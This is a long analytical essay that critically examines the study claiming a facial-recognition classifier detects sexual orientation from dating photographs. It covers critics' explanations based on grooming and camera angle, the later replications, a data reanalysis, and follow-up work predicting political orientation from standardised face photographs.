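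Kosinski and Wang also use the judges to answer critics who had said that dating-site photographs might be unusually revealing, since people post them to attract partners. The judges did no better than people in earlier studies who saw standardised laboratory photographs, so Kosinski and Wang conclude that the dating photographs were not especially revealing, "at least, not to humans". But if algorithms can detect cues in faces that people miss, as Kosinski and Wang believe, they could equally detect such cues in grooming or photography.

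For the last check, the researchers applied the classifier they had trained on the dating site to Facebook profile photographs of men who listed a male partner and liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". It distinguished these men from straight men on the dating site 74% of the time. Its accuracy was close to chance at distinguishing them from gay men on the dating site, so it was not simply recognising which website a picture came from. Kosinski and Wang conclude that the dating photographs were no more revealing than the Facebook ones.

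But the test included no straight men from Facebook. According to Howard, the researchers said they did not know how to find them. We therefore do not know how the classifier would have scored such men. If it had scored them much like the gay Facebook users, the 74% would reflect something peculiar to straight men's dating photographs. The gay men in the test had also made a point of saying they were gay, and may have shown it in their appearance too.

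### Eyeshadow, glasses and a survey

The best-known critique came from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell, then both at Google, and Alexander Todorov, a Princeton psychologist who studies how people judge faces. They began with the composite portraits that Wang and Kosinski had made by averaging many faces. The composite straight woman appeared to wear eyeshadow, and the lesbian did not. Glasses were visible on the gay man and, more faintly, on the lesbian. The straight man had a darker beard and darker skin than the gay man.

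To find out whether these differences reflected habits, they surveyed 8,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk. By Leuner's count, the questionnaire had 77 questions, including "Do you wear eyeshadow?" and "Do you have a beard?". Agüera y Arcas retells the results in a later book, *Who Are We Now?*. Straight women wore more make-up than lesbians at every age, although between a third and a half of straight women wore no eyeshadow and about half of lesbians in their mid-twenties did wear it. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people and were also more likely to say that they liked how they looked in them, which suggests that at least part of the difference is fashion rather than eyesight.

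The authors of the critique then tested how well such answers could predict orientation. For a pair of women, one straight and one lesbian, they used a simple rule: if only one wears eyeshadow, guess that she is the straight one, and otherwise flip a coin. The rule was right 63% of the time. The arithmetic is easy to follow. If a share p of straight women and a share q of lesbians wear eyeshadow, the rule's success rate is

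0.5 + (p − q) / 2

A rate of 63% therefore means a gap of 26 percentage points, for example 60% of straight women and 34% of lesbians answering yes. They then added six more yes/no questions, which asked whether the women wore any make-up, wore coloured lipstick, had long hair, had short hair, liked how they looked in glasses, and worked outdoors. With all seven answers, the success rate rose to 70%, nearly the same as the 71% that Wang and Kosinski's classifier achieved for women from one photograph.

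For comparison, the critics tested height. Very tall women were more common among the lesbians in the survey, but guessing that the taller of two women was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time. A real average difference between two groups can be almost useless for telling individuals apart. However, the height result doesn't show how much the shape of the face might reveal.

The survey works as a confound-only baseline. A few facts about presentation can match the classifier's score for women, and a photograph contains many more such details than seven answers do. But the survey cannot show that the classifier used those details. The respondents were not the people in the photographs, so the critics could not check whether the classifier's guess about each person matched a guess based on that person's answers. The questions are also about habits, whereas one photograph shows one occasion,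 so the fairer comparison may be with the classifier's 83% from five photographs, which the seven questions do not reach. Finally, the published survey figures cover only women, and the classifier did much better on men.

Kosinski and Wang accept most of their critics' facts, including that presentation differed between the groups. They had noticed the eye make-up, and they add that the lesbians in their sample smiled less and wore less revealing clothes than the straight women, and that straight men and lesbians often wore baseball caps, which cast a shadow on the forehead in the composites. But they reply that the faces "also seem to differ in terms of morphology", and they point to the outline result. Given the survey, a classifier with access to the pixels would very likely gain accuracy from the differences in presentation, but the survey cannot explain how the model with only 83 points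 did so well.

The authors also reply that even if the differences came entirely from grooming and lifestyle, the threat to gay people's privacy would not necessarily be smaller, since many such choices are unconscious and hard to give up. The critics' conclusion about privacy does not depend on who is right about face shape either. According to the summary in Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*, they conclude that the privacy concerns relate less to AI than to mass surveillance.

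### Can a camera angle look like a different jaw?

The critics attributed the outline result to camera angle. PinkNews' *Study claiming AIs can tell sexuality based on face shape* (2018) quotes their view that the obvious differences were "differences in culture, not in facial structure". Photographing a face from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller, while photographing it from above makes the jaw look smaller and the eyes bigger. Kosinski and Wang reported that gay men in their sample had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men. The same pattern would appear if the two groups had identical faces but straight men held the camera lower.

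The critics expected this because, they suggest, straight men tend to photograph themselves as a shorter partner would see them, and straight women as a taller partner would. Gay people seek partners who are on average their own height, so they should hold the camera nearer to eye level. The composites seemed consistent with this explanation. Nostrils are easier to see from below, and they were more prominent in the straight man than in the gay man, and in the lesbian than in the straight woman.

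The camera angle could have affected the landmark measurements even though Wang and Kosinski removed faces that were not looking towards the camera, because such a filter leaves some variation. Leuner, who rebuilt the procedure, allowed the head to tilt up or down by as much as 10 degrees. At that tilt, the tip of a nose that projects two centimetres moves about 3.5 millimetres up or down relative to the face behind it (2 cm × sin 10°). Dividing by the distance between the eyes does not correct for this, because nodding leaves that distance unchanged.

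Most of the evidence about how people hold the camera comes from two studies of selfies. Sedgewick, Flath and Elias (2017), in *Presenting Your Best Self(ie)*, had six assistants judge the camera position in 557 selfies from the dating app Tinder. Soranzo and Bruno repeated this with 2,000 selfies from Instagram, which people use for many purposes besides dating.

| Selfies | From below | Level | From above |
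|---|---|---|---|
| Men, Tinder | 38.2% | 44.9% | 16.9% |
| Women, Tinder | 16.6% | 57.9% | 25.5% |
| Men, Instagram | 20.8% | 45.5% | 33.7% |
| Women, Instagram | 18.4% | 32.3% | 49.3% |

The Tinder results support the first half of the argument, since the share of selfies taken from below was more than twice as high for men as for women. But Sedgewick and colleagues looked only at men seeking women and women seeking men, so they did not measure the angles that gay users chose. The second half of the argument is therefore an inference from average heights and composite portraits. Leuner later measured head angles in a new sample and found only weak correlations with sexual orientation.

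The Tinder figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the angle could explain. Suppose that gay men held the camera as the women on Tinder did, which would be a bigger difference from straight men than the critics propose. Given one selfie each of a gay man and a straight man, a rule based only on the three camera positions would then identify the gay man about 62% of the time. With five selfies of each, it might reach 75–80% if people chose the position independently each time. The angle could therefore conceivably account for much of the 75% scored from the outline alone, but it would not reach the 85% scored from all the facial features. In practice it would probably explain less, because people tend to repeat their angles and many profile photographs are not selfies (only 54% of the men's on Tinder were). However, measuring the angle precisely might explain more than using three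 broad categories does.

On Instagram, men took more selfies from above than from below, so the low angle seems to be a habit of men on dating sites rather than of men in general. Soranzo and Bruno caution that they compared different people on the two platforms, who may differ in other ways. But if straight men also avoid the low angle on Facebook, the classifier might have separated gay Facebook users from straight dating-site users partly by the angle, and it might have rated straight Facebook users just as likely to be gay. The Facebook check couldn't rule this out because it included no straight Facebook users.

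Agüera y Arcas makes a similar objection to that check. He thinks the important factor is whether people chose their own photographs, regardless of the website. He cites an experiment in which people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from photographs on social media, but only 52% when the men's friends had posted the pictures. He acknowledges that this control is imperfect because friends also choose flattering photographs. He also cites studies in which people did no better than chance with standardised photographs, while Kosinski and Wang cite laboratory studies in which people did better than chance. Leuner's review lists results on both sides, and this disagreement remains unresolved.

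The critics also took paired photographs of themselves, with and without glasses and from above and below. The pictures show how much a jaw can seem to change, but they do not show that such changes would alter the classifier's prediction. Showing that would require a counterfactual test on the classifier.

On the evidence available in 2018, camera angle was a plausible explanation that neither side had tested. The study had shown that measurements of apparent face shape predicted sexual orientation, and its critics had shown how apparent shape could change while the face stayed the same. Testing this explanation required recording the angle of each photograph and comparing gay and straight people at the same angle, or photographing everyone from the same position.

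### The hormone theory

Wang and Kosinski invoked the prenatal hormone theory, according to which gay men had too little exposure to androgens (male hormones) before birth and lesbians had too much. Androgens also influence how faces develop, so the theory predicts that gay men will have somewhat feminine faces and lesbians somewhat masculine ones. The composites seemed to fit this prediction.

The researchers became more cautious about this over time. The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* quotes an early draft, in which they wrote that their results "provide strong support" for the theory. In the study's abstract, they called the results "consistent with" it, though they still wrote that the results advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation. By the time of the *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang had reversed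 the argument and were using the theory to support their findings.

That use of the theory does not help settle whether the classifier relied on bones or on clothes. As Kosinski and Wang describe it, the theory predicts atypical preferences as well as atypical faces, so a lesbian who wears a baseball cap and no eyeshadow fits it just as well as one with a large jaw. The composites would therefore fit the theory in either case.

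One of the study's own results also fits poorly with the hormone account. Wang and Kosinski took a model trained only to tell men from women and tested how well its output separated gay people from straight people. It did only slightly better than guessing (last row of the first table). If gay men's faces differed from straight men's mainly by being more feminine, a measure of femininity should have come much closer to the orientation classifier's 81%. The gender model may have been a crude measure, but the orientation classifier apparently relied mostly on something else.

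The critics had simpler explanations for some details. Wang and Kosinski suggested that low exposure to androgens could explain the gay composite's fainter beard, and that testosterone, which can darken skin, could explain the straight composite's darker complexion. In the survey, gay men under 45 had stubble somewhat less often overall than straight men, but gay men around 30 and around 55 had it more often. A fixed effect from before birth could not produce that pattern by itself, but a fashion easily could. Straight men were also 29% more likely to work outdoors (39% among those under 31), so some of the darker skin may be a tan.

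None of this refutes the hormone theory. Agüera y Arcas himself writes that much evidence points to a basis for sexual orientation deeper than lifestyle. He objects that photographs people chose for a dating site are poor evidence of what that basis is, and on this point the critics have the stronger argument. The study did not measure hormones, and every feature it attributed to them could have arisen in other ways.

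## Did the sexual orientation result replicate?

Kosinski and Wang think it did. In their *Author Note*, they report that two teams "successfully replicated" the study with independently collected data. Each team was a single author: John Leuner, whose thesis tested the camera-angle argument, and Dawei Wang (not Yilun Wang, Kosinski's co-author). Both found that a classifier could tell photographs of gay and straight dating-site users apart, and that it still could with most of the face removed. The second finding is closer to what the critics had argued. Later, an anonymous reanalysis questioned whether the original scores could be reproduced from the data that Wang and Kosinski had shared.

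### A new sample from three websites

Leuner downloaded about 500,000 photographs from three dating sites and kept people aged 18 to 35 who were looking for partners of only one sex. Software removed small, hidden or turned faces. Reviewers then checked the remaining photographs by hand, without seeing anyone's stated orientation, until they had about 5,000 in each of the four groups. The final set had 20,910 photographs. Unlike the 2018 sample, it covered many countries, and most of the people were white or Asian. (The thesis gives the number of people as 10,372, but that is the number of men's photographs. The counts in its own table add up to 15,431 people.)

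Leuner rebuilt two of the 2018 models, one using VGG-Face embeddings and one using the 83 points that Face++ marks on a face. He added a third whose input was each photograph shrunk to a 5 by 5 grid of coloured squares. The table gives the AUCs as percentages.

| Model | Men, one photo | Women, one photo | Men, three photos | Women, three photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face, 2018 study | 81% | 71% | 88% | 76% |
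| VGG-Face, Leuner | 68% | 77% | 78% | 88% |
| Facial points, Leuner | 62% | 72% | 68% | 81% |
| 25 coloured squares, Leuner | 63% | 72% | 63% | 82% |

All three of Leuner's models did better than guessing, so the basic result held up in a new and more varied sample. But his models did better on women than on men, the reverse of the 2018 classifiers. He suggests that his data included some straight transgender women, whose faces or presentation may have made the two groups of women easier to separate. Different customs on the websites could also have caused the reversal.

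A more important difference is how informative the outline of the face was. Kosinski and Wang cite the outline as evidence that gay and straight faces differ in shape, and in their study it was at least as informative as any other part of the face. In Leuner's study, it was the least informative part for women and among the least informative for men. The most informative parts were the eyes for women and the eyes and eyebrows for men. A consistent difference in jaw shape should not depend so much on the sample, although Leuner's mix of ethnic groups may have obscured it.

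There are two reasons to be cautious about the three-photo scores. Leuner describes splitting the photographs at random into 20 parts but does not mention keeping each person's photographs together, so the model may have partly recognised people from its training data. Also, only 147 gay men and 246 straight men had three photographs. The single-photo scores are safer because about four in five people in the sample had only one photograph.

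A larger problem for all the scores is where the photographs were posted. Leuner's main site had too few gay users, so he added one site for gay men and another for lesbians. Every straight person came from the main site. About 90% of the gay men's photographs he downloaded, and 93% of the lesbians', came from the gay-only sites, and he chose photographs for review at random within each group. A model that recognised the website would therefore have scored very well without learning anything about gay people.

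Leuner mentions that websites may compress pictures differently and that a model could easily detect the difference. Compression would hardly affect the positions of facial points, but the sites may also have differed in their users' ages, nationalities and ways of posing, and he did not match the groups on any of these. Comparing gay and straight users of the main site would have removed the problem but left a smaller sample. The original 2018 study was better designed on this point because it took its dating photographs from one site.

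### Head angle, beards and glasses

Leuner also tested some of the critics' explanations, including camera angle. He correlated the head angles that Face++ had estimated for each photograph with sexual orientation. For pitch, the up-and-down tilt at the centre of the critics' argument, the correlation was 0.03 for men and 0.10 for women. If the angles follow a bell curve, a rule based on pitch alone would pick out the gay person in a pair about 52% of the time for men and 56% for women. Predictions based on the facial points did so 62% and 72% of the time.

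This is considerable evidence against the camera angle as the main explanation, at least in Leuner's sample. Straight women and gay men were more often photographed from above, as the critics predicted, but the differences were small. The largest correlation, 0.16, was for men's sideways head tilt. A sideways tilt does not change the distances between points on the face, so it could not directly help the model that used those distances.

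Leuner goes a little too far when he concludes that head pose is "not correlated" with orientation. Five of his six correlations were statistically significant, and he tested each angle separately, although a model can combine them. Errors in the estimated angles would also make the correlations look weaker than they are. He did not train a model on the angles alone or compare people photographed at the same angle, and either would have been a more direct test.

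In his sample, 57% of the straight men and 44% of the gay men had a beard, moustache or stubble, so guessing from facial hair alone would be right in about 56% of pairs. To remove this difference, he selected 1,969 photographs with facial hair and 1,969 without from each group of men, and retrained the VGG-Face model. Its AUC was 67%, compared with 68% before, so the model did not need the difference in facial hair.

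Leuner did the same for glasses, again for men only, and again got 67%. But 20% of both gay and straight men wore glasses in his photographs, so there was no difference to remove. The test would have been more useful for women, since 20% of the lesbians wore glasses and only 4% of the straight women did. He left women out because too few straight women wore glasses for a balanced sample.

Leuner also got the three critics' permission to run his models on the paired portraits they had taken of themselves. In each pair, the camera angle differed by more than 11 degrees, and the person wore glasses in one picture. The men also changed their facial hair, and the woman changed her make-up. All three models gave the same label to both pictures of each person. Leuner calculates that this would happen by chance once in 512 times.

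That calculation assumes that each model is equally likely to label any picture gay or straight. A model that labelled nearly everyone straight would give matching labels almost every time. Labels can also stay the same when the underlying probability changes a lot, say from 0.95 to 0.55. The model that used 25 coloured squares also passed the test, although the squares barely showed the shape of a face. Leuner suggests that it may have benefited from the similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes within each pair. The other two models may have benefited as well, so the test provides little evidence about whether they relied on bone structure.

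### Why the blurred photographs matter

The model using the 25 coloured squares scored 63% for men and 72% for women, compared with 62% and 72% for the model using the 83 facial points. The squares contain almost no information about the shape of the eyes, nose or jaw, although they show roughly where there is hair, a beard or background. When Leuner reduced each photograph to a single colour, the score from one picture was barely above chance. The useful information was therefore mostly in how light and colour varied across the picture.

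Balancing the samples for facial hair left the score almost unchanged, which at first sight counts against grooming as the explanation. Face shape also seems less likely, because blurring the photographs left most of the score intact.

The two results are compatible because photographs contain many overlapping cues. If a model can use skin brightness, lipstick, hair, a smile and jaw width, its score will fall only slightly when a researcher removes any one of them. Balancing the samples showed that facial hair was not necessary for the score, and blurring showed that colours were enough for a score nearly as high. Neither test shows how much the full model relied on each cue.

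Blurring the photographs is a more informative test than balancing facial hair, which removes only one of many possible differences in presentation. Blurring removes nearly all the detailed information about face shape, yet the AUC for a single photograph falls by only five percentage points. So a score of 68% or 77% from a sharp photograph is not, by itself, evidence that gay and straight people have differently shaped faces.

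In Leuner's data, gay men's and straight women's pictures tended to be brighter. He suggests make-up, skin, professional lighting, editing and the websites' own processing as possible reasons for the colour differences, but doesn't claim to know the cause. Some of these are self-presentation and would carry over to other photographs of the same people, while the websites' processing is an artifact. He can't separate these explanations because the gay and straight people were on different sites.

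The composite faces are just as ambiguous. Among the photographs that his VGG-Face model ranked as most and least likely to show a gay person, the gay men had slightly thinner faces and smaller jaws, as in 2018, and clearly bigger smiles. The dark foreheads that baseball caps had left in the 2018 composites were missing, so the model used other differences in this sample, where cap-wearing was not noticeable.

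### A replication or support for the critics?

The other study on Kosinski and Wang's list, Dawei Wang's *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), examined presentation directly by comparing photographs that gay and straight people had uploaded to a dating website. Gay people were more likely to wear glasses, and gay men's pictures were brighter on average than straight men's. The brightness result agrees with Leuner's. The glasses result agrees with the critics' survey but not with Leuner's result for men, as we'd expect of a fashion that varies between places.

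He then tested classifiers on photographs with much of the information removed. In one experiment, he covered more and more of each picture until only a thin border of background remained. In another, he blurred each picture down to three numbers, the brightness of its red, green and blue. Classifiers could still predict sexual orientation in both cases.

The border experiment is a negative control, since the border shows none of the face. Dawei Wang reports that the border did "significantly" better than chance, but even a small effect can be significant in a large sample. With 4,000 people in each group, an AUC of 0.513 would be significant. The experiment therefore shows that the background carried some information about orientation, but not that it carried much.

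In the same note, Kosinski and Wang list this paper as a successful replication and argue from their heat maps that their classifier ignored the background. Both findings could be true, because a background can contain a weak cue that a model does not need when the image also includes a face. But their heat maps could not rule out such cues, and Dawei Wang's experiment suggests that the background contained them.

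Whether the paper counts as a replication depends on which claim is meant. Dawei Wang agrees with Kosinski and Wang that algorithms can accurately classify people's orientation from ordinary photographs, and he presents his results as further evidence of a risk to privacy. He also found differences in presentation and showed that a classifier could use information from outside the face. These findings support the critics' explanation of the accuracy, but they do not show that face shape contributes nothing.

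### The reanalysis of the 2018 data

Wang and Kosinski posted anonymised data and code online so others could check their results. An anonymous psychologist and a collaborator checked them and sent their findings to the statistician Andrew Gelman. He published the findings in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, a blog post from February 2023 or later.

The reanalysts' first concern was how Wang and Kosinski had selected people. Wang and Kosinski wrote that they had randomly removed some users to make the gay and straight groups similar in size and age. In the code, the choice of users to remove depended on the order of the master file. The reanalysts took the version of that file online in March 2022, shuffled it five million times, and applied the removal procedure after each shuffle.

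| | Reported in 2018 | Range over five million shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Gay men | 3,947 | 3,994–4,110 |
| Lesbians | 3,441 | 3,760–3,846 |

Neither reported number was within the range, and the number of lesbians was 319 below the minimum. The reanalysts' "only viable conclusion" was that someone had sorted the file by hand. When they repeated the shuffles with the version online in February 2023, the counts were the same every time but still differed from the published ones.

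Gelman was not convinced that this was the only possible conclusion, though he thought the researchers had not put the dataset together quite as they had described. According to the comments at the top of the code, Wang and Kosinski had removed some variables and added a small amount of random noise to the rest, including age, to protect people's identities. The noise is another possible explanation, because the procedure balanced the groups by age and altered ages could change how many people it removed. It is unclear whether the noise could change the number of lesbians by more than 300.

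The other finding is much more serious, if it is right. The reanalysts shuffled the master file once, applied the selection procedure and refitted the regression. Every AUC was below 0.57, compared with the published 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. A little noise should not lower the AUC that much. Gelman wrote that it "appears to be a large systematic error".

However, the error could be in the reanalysis. If the code stores the labels in one table and the face embeddings in another, and matches them by row number, shuffling only one table would pair each person's label with someone else's face, and the model could only guess. According to comments in the code, the researchers had also "reordered" the embeddings, so this is an obvious thing to check. It is unclear from the post whether the labels and faces stayed matched.

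A rough calculation makes a mismatch of this kind more plausible. Suppose the original selection favoured men who were easy to classify, and a shuffled sample replaced half of them with men who carried no signal at all. The AUC should still be around 0.65, because the remaining men would keep their signal. A complete mismatch would give scores scattered around 0.50, and with only about 200 people in each group, as in the five-photo comparison, chance alone could push a score to 0.55. Scores below 0.57 therefore look more like the result of a mismatch than of a biased selection, but settling the question requires running the code.

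Gelman thought the reanalysts seemed careful, but said he had not examined the raw data or tried to run their code. His correspondent believed someone had manipulated the data, but the results do not establish that. Gelman's post contains no reply from Kosinski, Wang or the journal, and the March 2022 version of the *Author Note* predates the second half of the reanalysis. The authors still need to explain the discrepancy in the counts, and someone independent needs to check the low AUCs.

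If the 2018 file turned out to be unusable, there would be no evidence for the highest scores, including the 91% that the press reported. But this would not affect what Leuner and Dawei Wang found in their own photographs.

### Did better photographs explain what human judges could see?

Psychologists had already had a similar argument about human judges. Many experiments had found that people could guess sexual orientation from a photograph slightly better than chance. Cox, Devine and colleagues (2016) argued in *Inferences About Sexual Orientation* that this was an artifact of picture quality.

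Researchers combined photographs of gay and straight people from online personal ads with invented statements, some of which fit a stereotype. Participants judged the gay people to be gay more often than the straight people, but the difference was not significant once the gay people's pictures were no higher in quality than the straight people's.

Cox and his team also considered whether gay men's faces looked more feminine, as other researchers had proposed. They asked 20 students to rate the men's faces for femininity, then used the femininity and quality ratings together to predict who was gay. Quality predicted orientation (a standardised weight of 0.50), but femininity added little (0.11). Their reported statistics imply that they had only about 42 faces, so the analysis could have missed a real but modest effect of femininity.

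Rule, Johnson and Freeman (2016), in *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences*, replied that Cox's team had found a flaw in its own photographs and wrongly assumed that everyone else's had it too. They re-examined the 13 sets of internet photographs used in their own published experiments, 12 from dating sites and one from Facebook. At least 30 people rated the quality of the pictures in each set from 1 to 7. Eight sets showed no significant difference in quality between gay and straight people's pictures. Straight people had the better pictures in four sets, and gay people had the better pictures, as Cox's team had described, in only one.

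They then used an image-quality algorithm to check the exact pictures in each of their 61 studies. In 57 of them, gay and straight people's pictures did not differ significantly in quality. That count depends on a strict significance threshold, which the researchers adopted because they were making so many comparisons. At the usual threshold, nine studies showed a difference, compared with about three expected by chance. A difference was also unlikely from the start in 11 of the 61 studies, which used laboratory photographs taken under identical conditions. Still, the average difference was close to zero, so better pictures of gay people are unlikely to explain the results of the whole literature.

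A later article, *Debunking the 'gaydar' myth* (Cox, Bischmann and colleagues, 2017), shifted the argument to base rates. The experiments usually showed equal numbers of gay and straight people, and participants were right about 60% of the time. If only 5% of people were gay, the same accuracy would mean that 93% of those called gay were straight. This is a good reason not to trust such guesses in everyday life. But a balanced sample is a good way to find out whether photographs contain any signal, so the article is wrong to call the equal numbers an error in the experiments. The base-rate argument also does not make the argument about picture quality any stronger.

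Rule and his co-authors therefore have the better case about human judges, but their data are less reassuring about classifiers. Human judges receive no labels, so if they assume that better pictures belong to gay people, they will do worse on a set where the opposite is true. A classifier learns from its training data which group has the better pictures, so it can use a quality difference in either direction. Five of the 13 sets had such a difference. In the most extreme set, the average quality rating was 4.45 for straight women and 3.07 for gay women. If the ratings follow a bell curve, quality alone would be enough to tell which woman is straight in about 83% of pairs of one straight and one gay woman.

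### Face shape remains untested

Three researchers or teams have reported, from separately collected photographs, that a model can tell gay and straight dating-site users apart. The size of the effect is uncertain because Leuner used a mix of websites and there are open questions about the 2018 data. But Dawei Wang's results do not depend on either dataset, and he and the critics found enough differences in how gay and straight users present themselves to expect a model to have some success.

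The evidence for a difference in face shape is much weaker. It comes mainly from models that used facial points. Wang and Kosinski took those points from pictures that people had chosen for a dating profile, as did Leuner. Neither study held expression constant. Outsiders cannot use the shared file to recheck the 2018 result for the outline of the face, because Wang and Kosinski removed the points' locations to protect people's anonymity. None of these studies tested a classifier on standardised photographs of gay and straight people.

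## Does the signal survive when the photographs are standardised?

Researchers have run the missing test for a different trait, political orientation. They photographed people in a laboratory under identical conditions, and a model could still predict their politics, although not very well. This is better evidence that the face itself carries some information about a sensitive trait than any dating-site study provides, but it does not show that the information is inborn.

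### A million profile photographs

The laboratory study followed Kosinski's 2021 study, which used one profile picture from each of 1,085,795 people. The pictures came from a dating site in the United States, Canada and Britain or from Facebook in the United States. Kosinski compares his model's 72% accuracy on the American dating site with 55% for human judges and 66% for a 100-item personality questionnaire.

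The 55% comes from a review of earlier experiments with other photographs, so it is only a rough benchmark. The questionnaire is a fairer comparison, because Facebook users in the study had taken it and the model scored 73% on their photographs. But it measured personality, and Kosinski had removed its two questions about voting.

When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the AUC was between 65% and 71%, depending on the sample. Software had estimated these traits from the pictures, and its errors could have left some demographic differences between the people compared. But Kosinski also had self-reported ages and genders for the Facebook users, and ethnicity labels assigned by an assistant for 27,023 of them. When he used these, the AUC was again 71%.

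He then tested how well pose and expression could predict politics without the rest of the face. Among Facebook users, head orientation alone scored 58%, emotional expression 57%, and facial hair and glasses 51–52%. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and to look surprised more often and disgusted less often. Together, these features scored 59%, far below the full model's 73%.

This confound-only baseline shows that the measured features were not enough to produce the result. But it left out make-up, lighting and picture quality, and the software's estimates of pose and expression were imperfect. Kosinski suggested standardised photographs as the next step.

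### The laboratory study

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, analysed photographs of 591 people taken at a private American university in 2018 and 2019. Participants removed their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and wiped their faces until a fresh wipe showed no make-up. They wore a black T-shirt and pulled their hair back. The camera was level with their eyes and at a fixed distance from the chair. Staff checked that both ears looked the same size, to make sure the head was not turned, and asked participants to breathe out slowly and relax their faces. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis chose the best picture of each person and cropped it from the hairline to the chin.

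Participants also answered five questions about their voting and political views, which the researchers combined into one score. To remove demographics, they fitted a regression that predicted this score from age, gender and whether three assistants had all judged the person to be white. They then subtracted the prediction:

adjusted score = actual score − score predicted from age, gender and ethnicity

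A woman whose views were typical of women of her age and ethnicity would therefore have an adjusted score of zero. The researchers turned each photograph into an embedding of 256 numbers and trained a linear regression to predict the adjusted score from those numbers. They predicted each person's score with a model trained on everyone else.

The predicted and actual scores correlated at r = .22, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Age, gender and ethnicity alone gave .23, and adding the face-based prediction raised this to .31. The researchers then repeated the analysis on only the 436 participants whom all the assistants had judged to be white, because the other 155 were too varied a group for a single label. The correlation for the face-based prediction was again .22.

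They also applied the model to official profile pictures of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians, and its predictions correlated with party at .13. This was a hard test because the model had been trained on students with neutral expressions, while most of the politicians were smiling. Part of the .13 may reflect gender, but the correlation was still .10 among men and .12 among women, which an artifact of the university's photography could not have produced.

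The paper's results for human raters add little support. The abstract reports a correlation of .21, close to the algorithm's, but that figure is for the average of 11 people's ratings, and only 145 of the faces had that many. It was also the highest of 15 results. A single rating had a correlation of .02, indistinguishable from chance, and the average of eight had .10. Averaging k ratings can multiply the correlation of a typical single rating by at most √k, so 11 raters should have raised .02 to no more than about .07. The rest was probably due to chance in which faces received 11 ratings.

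### How large is a correlation of .22?

The model explains about 5% of the variation in political scores (the square of the correlation). Its typical error in guessing someone's score is only 2.4% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone. Kosinski and his co-authors compare the result with how well job interviews predict job performance (.20), and they agree that the model does not conclusively determine anyone's views.

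To compare .22 with the 72% from profile photographs, we can convert it to an AUC. Suppose that liberals and conservatives are equally numerous and that the model's predictions follow a bell curve of the same width in each group. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.44 / 0.976 ≈ 0.45

and the AUC is

Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.32) ≈ 0.625

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The model would therefore pick out the liberal in about five of every eight pairs. The table applies the same conversion to the other results. The 2021 study reported AUCs and the laboratory study correlations, so the remaining figures are calculated.

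| Prediction of political orientation | r | Variation explained | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile photographs | .38 | 14% | 72% |
| Profile photographs, same age, gender and ethnicity | .31 | 10% | 68% |
| Laboratory photographs plus age, gender and ethnicity | .31 | 10% | 68% |
| Age, gender and ethnicity only, laboratory sample | .23 | 5% | 63% |
| Laboratory photographs, demographics removed | .22 | 5% | 63% |
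| Laboratory model applied to politicians | .13 | 2% | 57% |

The fairest comparison is between the 68% for matched profile photographs and the 63% for laboratory photographs with demographics removed. Differences in grooming, pose and expression may explain the five-point drop, but there are at least two other possible reasons.

One difference is the size of the training set. The 2021 model was trained on hundreds of thousands of faces and the laboratory model on 590, and a model trained on so few examples will miss weak patterns. The other difference is who was compared. On the dating site, 27% of users called themselves conservative and 23% liberal, and Kosinski left out everyone else, including centrists and people who did not know. The laboratory study kept people with moderate views, who are harder to classify. If a model's predictions have a correlation of .22 with a bell-shaped political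 scale, the AUC would be about 60% for separating the more liberal half from the more conservative half, but about 66% for separating the most liberal quarter from the most conservative quarter.

These conversions are rough, because most of the students were liberal and their scores did not follow a bell curve. The sample was also small, and the study's margin of error for the correlation runs from .15 to .30, which corresponds to an AUC of 58–67%. So standardised photographs still carry a signal, but we cannot tell from these two studies how much of the original signal came from self-presentation.

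### What standardisation leaves in

The protocol removed make-up, beards and clothes as cues, but a person's face at rest also reflects how they live. The researchers' heat map showed that the model relied on the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose, the groove above the upper lip and the corners of the mouth. People can pluck their eyebrows, and both the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth move with expression. Software rated the photographs for six emotions, and its ratings did not predict politics (r = .00). This is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on obvious smiles or frowns, but the software might miss a slight habitual tension around the mouth.

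The only specific difference the researchers found was that liberals had smaller lower faces. Predictions based on this measurement had a correlation of .11 with politics, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation that the full model explained. Nobody has identified the features behind the rest.

Even the lower-face result has more than one explanation. People with larger lower faces tended to have a higher body mass index (r = .28), so the measurement may partly reflect weight. Body mass index did not significantly predict politics, but only 274 people had reported their height and weight. A raised chin also makes the lower face look larger, a point also made about dating-site photographs. Staff told participants how to hold their chins, and the researchers averaged each face with its mirror image, which cancels sideways turns but not an upward tilt. Kosinski and his co-authors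 doubt that head orientation mattered much, because its correlation with politics was only .10 even in uncontrolled profile pictures. That argument is reasonable for the whole result but weaker for the lower face, because the lower-face effect is about the same size.

Skin colour, measured on the cheeks, did not predict politics, but acne, sun damage or other differences in skin texture still might. Social class and region can affect politics as well as diet, dental care and exposure to the sun. The category "white" includes people of many ancestries, who may differ on average in both their faces and their politics. The protocol controlled for none of these factors. The same links could exist among politicians, so the transfer test does not rule them out either.

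The participants were also volunteers from one university, with an average age of 22. Kosinski and colleagues argue that using a young, liberal sample probably makes their estimate too low, since the participants' lifestyles have had little time to affect their faces and there were few conservatives to learn from. That may be true, but a single campus could have its own confounds, for example if many of its conservatives were athletes.

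Critics object to the whole line of research. Genetic Literacy Project's *Do you have a conservative face* (2022) argues that the premise of the 2021 study "still fits squarely within physiognomy", the old practice of reading character from the face. The law blog barnoldlaw (2024) quotes a 1778 definition of physiognomy as judging the mind from the lasting form of the body, ignoring temporary signs of emotion. The laboratory study fits this definition better than the 2021 study because it tried to remove those temporary signs.

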